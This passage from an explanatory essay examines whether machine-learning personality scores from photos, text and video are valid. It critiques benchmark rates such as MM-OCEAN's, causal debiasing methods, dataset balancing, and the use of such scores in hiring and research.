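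The results were modest even for convergent validity. Only 44 of the papers explicitly described separate data for training, choosing settings and final testing. Among those that Novikov and colleagues could compare, the highest credible correlations with self-reported traits were between 0.42 and 0.48, mostly from text and other records of online behaviour. Two different Big Five questionnaires usually correlate at 0.6 to 0.9, so a score that correlates with a questionnaire at 0.45 is clearly related to it but can't replace it.

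Discriminant validity looks worse. Bleidorn and Hopwood describe a model built on Facebook likes in which liking the brand "Hello Kitty" indicated youth, high openness, low conscientiousness, low agreeableness and high neuroticism. When several scores use the same cue, they become correlated even if the traits aren't. In a study of Facebook language that they cite, the average correlation between different traits was 0.29 for the model's scores and 0.19 for the questionnaires. Novikov and colleagues saw the same problem in two image studies, the Russian face data and the Twitter profile pictures, where a predicted trait often correlated less with its own questionnaire score than with the other traits.

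Bleidorn and Hopwood mention a study of 167 Facebook users in which neuroticism correlated at 0.18 with the length of a person's surname. The researchers had tested more than 160 features against five traits, and 74 features correlated significantly with at least one. If the tests were independent, about 36 would do so by chance, so the surname result is easy to dismiss as chance. Correlations with cats and vegetables are harder to dismiss because they may reflect real interests or tastes that go with a trait. Bleidorn and Hopwood point out that researchers can't yet tell whether machine scores measure traits or these related characteristics.

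To check content directly, one of the text studies in the review by Novikov and colleagues compared the passages its model picked out with those that two personality researchers marked as revealing. The model and the researchers agreed on openness and agreeableness, but for the other three traits their agreement was no better than chance. Psychologists could mark regions of photographs in the same way. Disagreement would show where the claim that a model has learned the trait most needs support, though it wouldn't prove the model wrong, since people also misjudge personality from rooms.

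Criterion validity is easy to overrate. In another study from the review, a network trained on faces and questionnaires scored new photographs of teachers and entertainers. Both groups scored high on liveliness, but only the entertainers stood out for low emotional stability. Photographs of entertainers are often publicity shots, and a network that responded to make-up and studio lighting could give the same result, so the difference doesn't establish that the network detected personality. *Psychometric and Validity Issues in Machine Learning Approaches to Personality Assessment* (Tay, Woo and colleagues, 2020), which discusses social media text, treats this as a question of whether and how personality causes the differences in the scores.

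### What each kind of label can support

The label limits what even a perfect prediction could mean.

| Label | Best claim that perfect accuracy could support |
|---|---|
| Tag-derived | People post pictures like this one with words from the "high" list. |
| Attributed | Strangers who see this picture will judge the person to be organised. |
| Self-reported | The person who posted this picture describes themselves as organised. |

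Evidence for one of these claims does not establish another, however accurate the model is. In a text study that Novikov and colleagues describe, a model trained on strangers' ratings of forum posts predicted self-reported traits in two other text collections worse than a constant guess would have. The kind of text changed along with the kind of label, so the change in labels may not fully explain the poor result.

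Self-reports come closest to what most people mean by personality, but they are still self-descriptions. Their measurement error also limits how accurately a model can legitimately predict them. If a questionnaire has a reliability of 0.72, as openness did in the Russian data, a model's predictions can't correlate with its scores above $\sqrt{0.72} \approx 0.85$ unless they also capture the questionnaire's errors. The review lists one study, using profiles and text, with accuracies of 95% to 100% on all five traits. Results this high are a reason to look for leakage because, as Novikov and colleagues remark, people who take the same test twice don't agree with themselves that well.

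### Right ratings and wrong cues

If the match between score and label can't show what a model relied on, researchers can try asking the model about the evidence. The MM-OCEAN benchmark does this with 1,104 clips from First Impressions and 5,320 multiple-choice questions. Kang and colleagues tested 27 vision-language models on it in 2026.

Kang and colleagues built the questions in three steps. A language model first listed small observable events in each clip, such as a glance to the side, and 24 people checked the lists. A second model received the crowd's trait ratings and explained each one by citing some of these events. A third wrote the questions, each with six options. Some ask which trait a behaviour supports, and others ask when or where in the frame something happened.

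A clip counts as correctly rated if the model gets at least three of the five traits right, and as grounded if it answers at least half of the clip's questions correctly. The models also explained their ratings, and an explanation passes if an AI judge scores it at least 7 out of 10. Combining these results gives four rates. The last column shows the average for the three best closed models, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

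| Rate | What it counts | All 27 models | Best three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prejudice | correctly rated clips that fail on the questions | 51% | 15% |
| Confabulation | correctly rated clips with a poor explanation | 69% | 48% |
| Integration failure | clips that pass on the questions but have wrong ratings | 47% | 33% |
| Holistic grounding | clips that pass on all three | 10% | 30% |

These figures are a good reason not to rank models by their ratings alone. GPT-4o-mini rated 47.6% of traits correctly but answered only 17.5% of the questions correctly, close to the 16.7% expected from guessing among six options. A model could match its rating accuracy without looking at the clips, because the crowd's rating is "medium" for 47.5% of the traits. A program that always answered "medium" would do about as well, and eight of the 27 models did worse than that. Kang and colleagues list 20% as the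 random baseline, which is far too easy to beat.

The name "prejudice rate" suggests that the models reached those ratings without evidence. The rate doesn't measure that. If a model answers each question correctly with probability $q$, and its answers have nothing to do with whether its ratings are right, then on a clip with $m$ questions it fails with probability

$$\sum_{k<m/2} \binom{m}{k} q^k (1-q)^{m-k}$$

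The average clip has 4.8 questions. Assuming equal numbers of clips with four, five and six questions, the formula gives the expected rates below.

| Model | Questions right | Expected prejudice rate | Published rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.6% | 10% | 10.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 66.4% | 14% | 15.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.7% | 39% | 40.7% |
| GPT-4o | 31.9% | 71% | 69.7% |

For these models, the prejudice rate is almost exactly what the difficulty of the questions predicts, so it adds very little to the percentage of questions answered correctly. If the models had based their ratings on the events in the questions, they should have rated clips better when they understood those events, and the published rates should be clearly lower than predicted. They are not, which indirectly supports the suspicion of Kang and colleagues, though the calculation ignores differences in difficulty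 between clips. A proper test would compare the failure rate on correctly rated clips with the rate on wrongly rated ones.

Even then, a model can fail a question for several reasons. The models did worst on locating events in the frame (31% on average) and timing small changes of expression (35%). A fair judge of character may not need either skill. Other questions have debatable answers. In one clip, the speaker's gaze drifts down and to the left while he talks. GPT-4o took this as a sign of careful thought and high conscientiousness, but the official answer was low extraversion. That answer came from a language model that was given the crowd's ratings and had to justify them. Nobody asked the crowd workers what they had noticed. Kang and colleagues warn that the choice of questions and wrong options may account for part of the rate.

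A failed question also isn't evidence that the model relied on the background. MM-OCEAN records backgrounds as one of four kinds of observation, alongside expressions, actions and sounds. But none of the seven question types is about the background, and Kang and colleagues report no results for each kind of observation. The models also listed their own observations and labelled each one by kind, so counting the background items would show how often they cite the background. Replacing the background and having the model rate the clip again would show whether it affects the rating, which the model's stated reasons can't establish.

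The labels also limit what accuracy can show, because they record traits that the crowd attributed to the speakers. A model that passed on every clip would have matched the crowd's impressions and a plausible account of them, but it might still be wrong about the speakers.

### Cropping and balancing

The simplest way for developers to remove a suspected proxy is to crop out the background, which stops a model from using the room if they crop the training pictures too. Cropping doesn't remove differences in age, sex, lighting and camera, which may explain part of the results from cropped Russian faces. It also discards cues with some validity, such as a varied collection of books.

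Tags for selfies without a background also showed no sign of measuring personality. In *Expected most of the results, but some others...surprised me*, 38 students took selfies with a neutral expression and no background, and two commercial tagging services still described them with words like "confident" and "friendly". The researchers condensed the tags into nine factors and used these to predict the students' questionnaire scores. The factors explained between 20% and 27% of the variance, depending on the trait, but with 38 people, nine columns of random numbers would explain about 24% ($9/37$). Of the 45 links between factors and traits, two passed a lenient 10% significance test, and chance would produce four or five. However, a sample this small could easily miss a weak relation.

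Balancing leaves the objects in the pictures but removes their link with the labels. On the first site in the cat example, a developer could give each introvert's cat picture a weight of two thirds and each extravert's a weight of two, and adjust the weights of the pictures without cats to match. Cats would then make up 20% of both groups, the cat rule would score 50%, and training would no longer reward it.

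Balancing the dataset works for a proxy that the developer has thought of and labelled. But twenty objects that can each be present or absent give more than a million combinations, and no dataset has enough pictures to balance them all. Even after the developer balances cats, introverts' pictures may still show more scratching posts and scratched sofas, and the model can use those instead.

Balancing also means deciding what counts as evidence. If introverts really post more cats, the first site's 60% was real information, and balancing removes it. That is right for a product that claims to judge faces, but wrong for one that claims to predict questionnaire answers from whatever people post. To find out what a model has learned without losing any information, it's better to leave the training data alone and balance only the test pictures. If accuracy falls from 68% to 60% when cats are equally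 common in both groups, the developer knows roughly how much of the model's accuracy depended on cats and what went with them.

### Adjusting for race, gender and age

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased Multimodal Personality Understanding through Dual Causal Intervention*, try to remove misleading associations inside the network. Their method starts from a confounder, which is something that affects both the input and the label. They use the back-door formula, a standard tool of causal analysis:

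$$P(Y \mid do(X)) = \sum_c P(Y \mid X, c)\,P(c)$$

Here $X$ is the video, $Y$ is the trait label and $c$ is a value of the confounder. The term $do(X)$ means setting $X$ by intervention rather than observing it.

In an invented example, half the speakers are older, and crowd workers call 60% of older speakers organised but only 40% of younger ones. Bookshelves stand behind 80% of older speakers and 20% of younger ones, but the workers ignore the shelves. Among speakers with a bookshelf, $0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 56\%$ are called organised, against 44% of the others, so a network would learn to rate speakers with bookshelves as more organised. The formula removes this false link by weighting the two age groups by their share of all speakers, which gives $0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 50\%$ with or without a bookshelf.

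Adjusting for age removes the link between bookshelves and higher ratings because age fully accounts for it. If workers also rated people with bookshelves higher within each age group, that part of the link would remain. Zhu and colleagues' network treats race, gender and age as the confounders for the visual input, but not rooms, pets, plants or lighting. This step can therefore remove a background cue only to the extent that the cue differs between racial, gender or age groups.

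The network also departs from the formula. For each combination of race, gender and age, it stores the average of the image features. It then adds a weighted mixture of these averages to each new video's own features. The formula uses the same weights $P(c)$ for every video, but the network gives more weight to the averages that match the current video. Its weights are therefore closer to $P(c \mid X)$, which the adjustment is supposed to replace, and the network may be adding information about a person's apparent group.

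A second module is meant to handle confounders that nobody has measured, such as a passing mood or, in principle, a room. It uses a different rule, the front-door formula, which requires that no unmeasured factor affect both the input and the intermediate features, but Zhu and colleagues' causal diagram includes such a factor. They don't test whether the module makes the network less sensitive to rooms. Scenes come up in only one of three hand-picked examples, where a static scene had misled another model about a speaker's extraversion.

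Zhu and colleagues' main result is an accuracy of 92.11% on the extended First Impressions data. They define accuracy as the "inverse mean absolute error", evidently one minus the average error, so 92.11% is not a share of correct answers. Always predicting the average scores about 88% on this scale. The version of their network that used only the transcript scored 87.9%, and its predictions explained 7% of the variance. The full network did improve on guessing, cutting the average error from about 0.12 to 0.079 and explaining 54% of the variance. It beat the best earlier method by 0.12 percentage points, which reduced the error by 1.5%.

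Higher accuracy is odd evidence that bias has been removed, because crowd workers' stereotypes about age and sex shaped the labels in both the training and test clips. Ignoring age and sex would normally make a network slightly less accurate on these labels. The network scored 91.47% without its two causal modules and higher with them, so the modules helped it match the crowd. They may have improved its features in some general way, or supplied the information about age and sex that the crowd had used.

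The fairness results are more relevant. The average gap between demographic groups' predicted scores was 0.199, about 8% smaller than the 0.216 from the best earlier method. Most of the gap remains, and it is unclear how large it should be. In separate work, Tay, Woo and colleagues define bias as a trained model functioning differently between subgroups. By that definition, neither a gap in average scores nor its absence is enough to show whether a model is biased, since the groups may differ on the trait.

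Zhu and colleagues also tested their network on groups that were rare or missing in training. It scored 93.2% on Asian speakers after training on white ones, compared with 91.9% for the earlier method. This is the right kind of test because the conditions change between training and testing. But both networks did about as well on the unfamiliar group as on the ordinary test, or better, which suggests that the group's labels are closer together and so easier to predict on this scale. The score of a constant guess for each group would show whether they are. A similar split by room, such as training on bedrooms and testing on offices, would show whether the network relies on the background.

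### When prediction is enough

Some users don't care what a model has learned. A company that sends out concert offers wants more replies, whether its model detected extraversion or party photographs. Bleidorn and Hopwood agree that focusing on prediction has considerable advantages. In one of the studies they review, scores from Facebook likes predicted outcomes such as substance use and political attitudes better than friends' judgements did. For a few outcomes, including the size of a person's social network, the scores also predicted better than the person's own questionnaire.

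The reply works for the cat rule on the first site. Someone who writes to 2,000 people there at random will reach about 1,000 introverts. Writing to the 2,000 people with cat pictures will reach 1,500. The other 500 get an irrelevant message, which does them little harm, and the sender can count the responses each month and stop when the rule stops working.

A sender who can count replies to messages can train a model directly on those replies, without a personality score. The score is most useful when nobody has measured the outcome, but then nobody can check the prediction. Using the score in that case means assuming that it behaves like the trait, so its validity still matters.

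It also fails when people can react to the rule. Suppose a hiring product favours applicants with a bookshelf behind them, and 30% of organised applicants and 10% of disorganised ones have one. If half of the applicants without a shelf put one up before the interview, the shares rise to 65% and 55%, and the rule's accuracy falls from 60% to 55%. If all of them do, it falls to 50%. Careful habits would be harder to fake than a shelf. An applicant also has a stronger claim to a correct answer than someone on a mailing list, and it is a poor explanation for a rejection that the rule is right more often than chance.

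Research is another use where prediction isn't enough. Economists who relate photo-based scores to wages, as Guenzel and colleagues do, want to learn about the trait. Let $T$ be the trait, $P$ the predicted score and $Y$ the wage, all scaled to a standard deviation of 1, and let $r$ be the correlation between $T$ and $P$. The difference $T - P$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2(1-r)}$, and so

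$$|\operatorname{corr}(T,Y) - \operatorname{corr}(P,Y)| \le \sqrt{2(1-r)}$$

At $r = 0.25$, a typical value for faces, the limit is 1.22, so the score could correlate with wages in the opposite direction from the trait. Differences in practice are smaller. Novikov and colleagues cite a survey of published correlations, which found that when a measure and its stand-in correlated at 0.3, their correlations with an outcome differed by less than 0.1 in 45% of cases. The difference was at least 0.1 in the other 55%, and many correlations between personality and wages would be no larger than 0.1. The survey recommends avoiding stand-ins that correlate below 0.5 with the original measure.

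A personality score is most misleading when its errors are related to the outcome. If a conscientiousness score correlates at 0.5 with picture quality, and picture quality correlates at 0.3 with income, the score will correlate at about 0.15 with income even if conscientiousness has no effect on income. Random errors, by contrast, would only weaken a true correlation.

Psychologists have tried relying on prediction before. In 1943 the developers of the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a test for psychiatric patients, chose questions purely because patients with different diagnoses answered them differently. Bleidorn and Hopwood find the similarity to machine learning striking. The test told the groups apart, but its scales shared questions, some questions had no obvious connection with the disorder, and the doctors' diagnoses used to choose them were unreliable. Later versions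 relied less on such questions and more on theory. In the meantime, researchers began calling the scales by number instead of by the name of a disorder. A company that defends its photo scores on prediction alone could likewise sell them to employers under numbers instead of trait names such as "conscientiousness".
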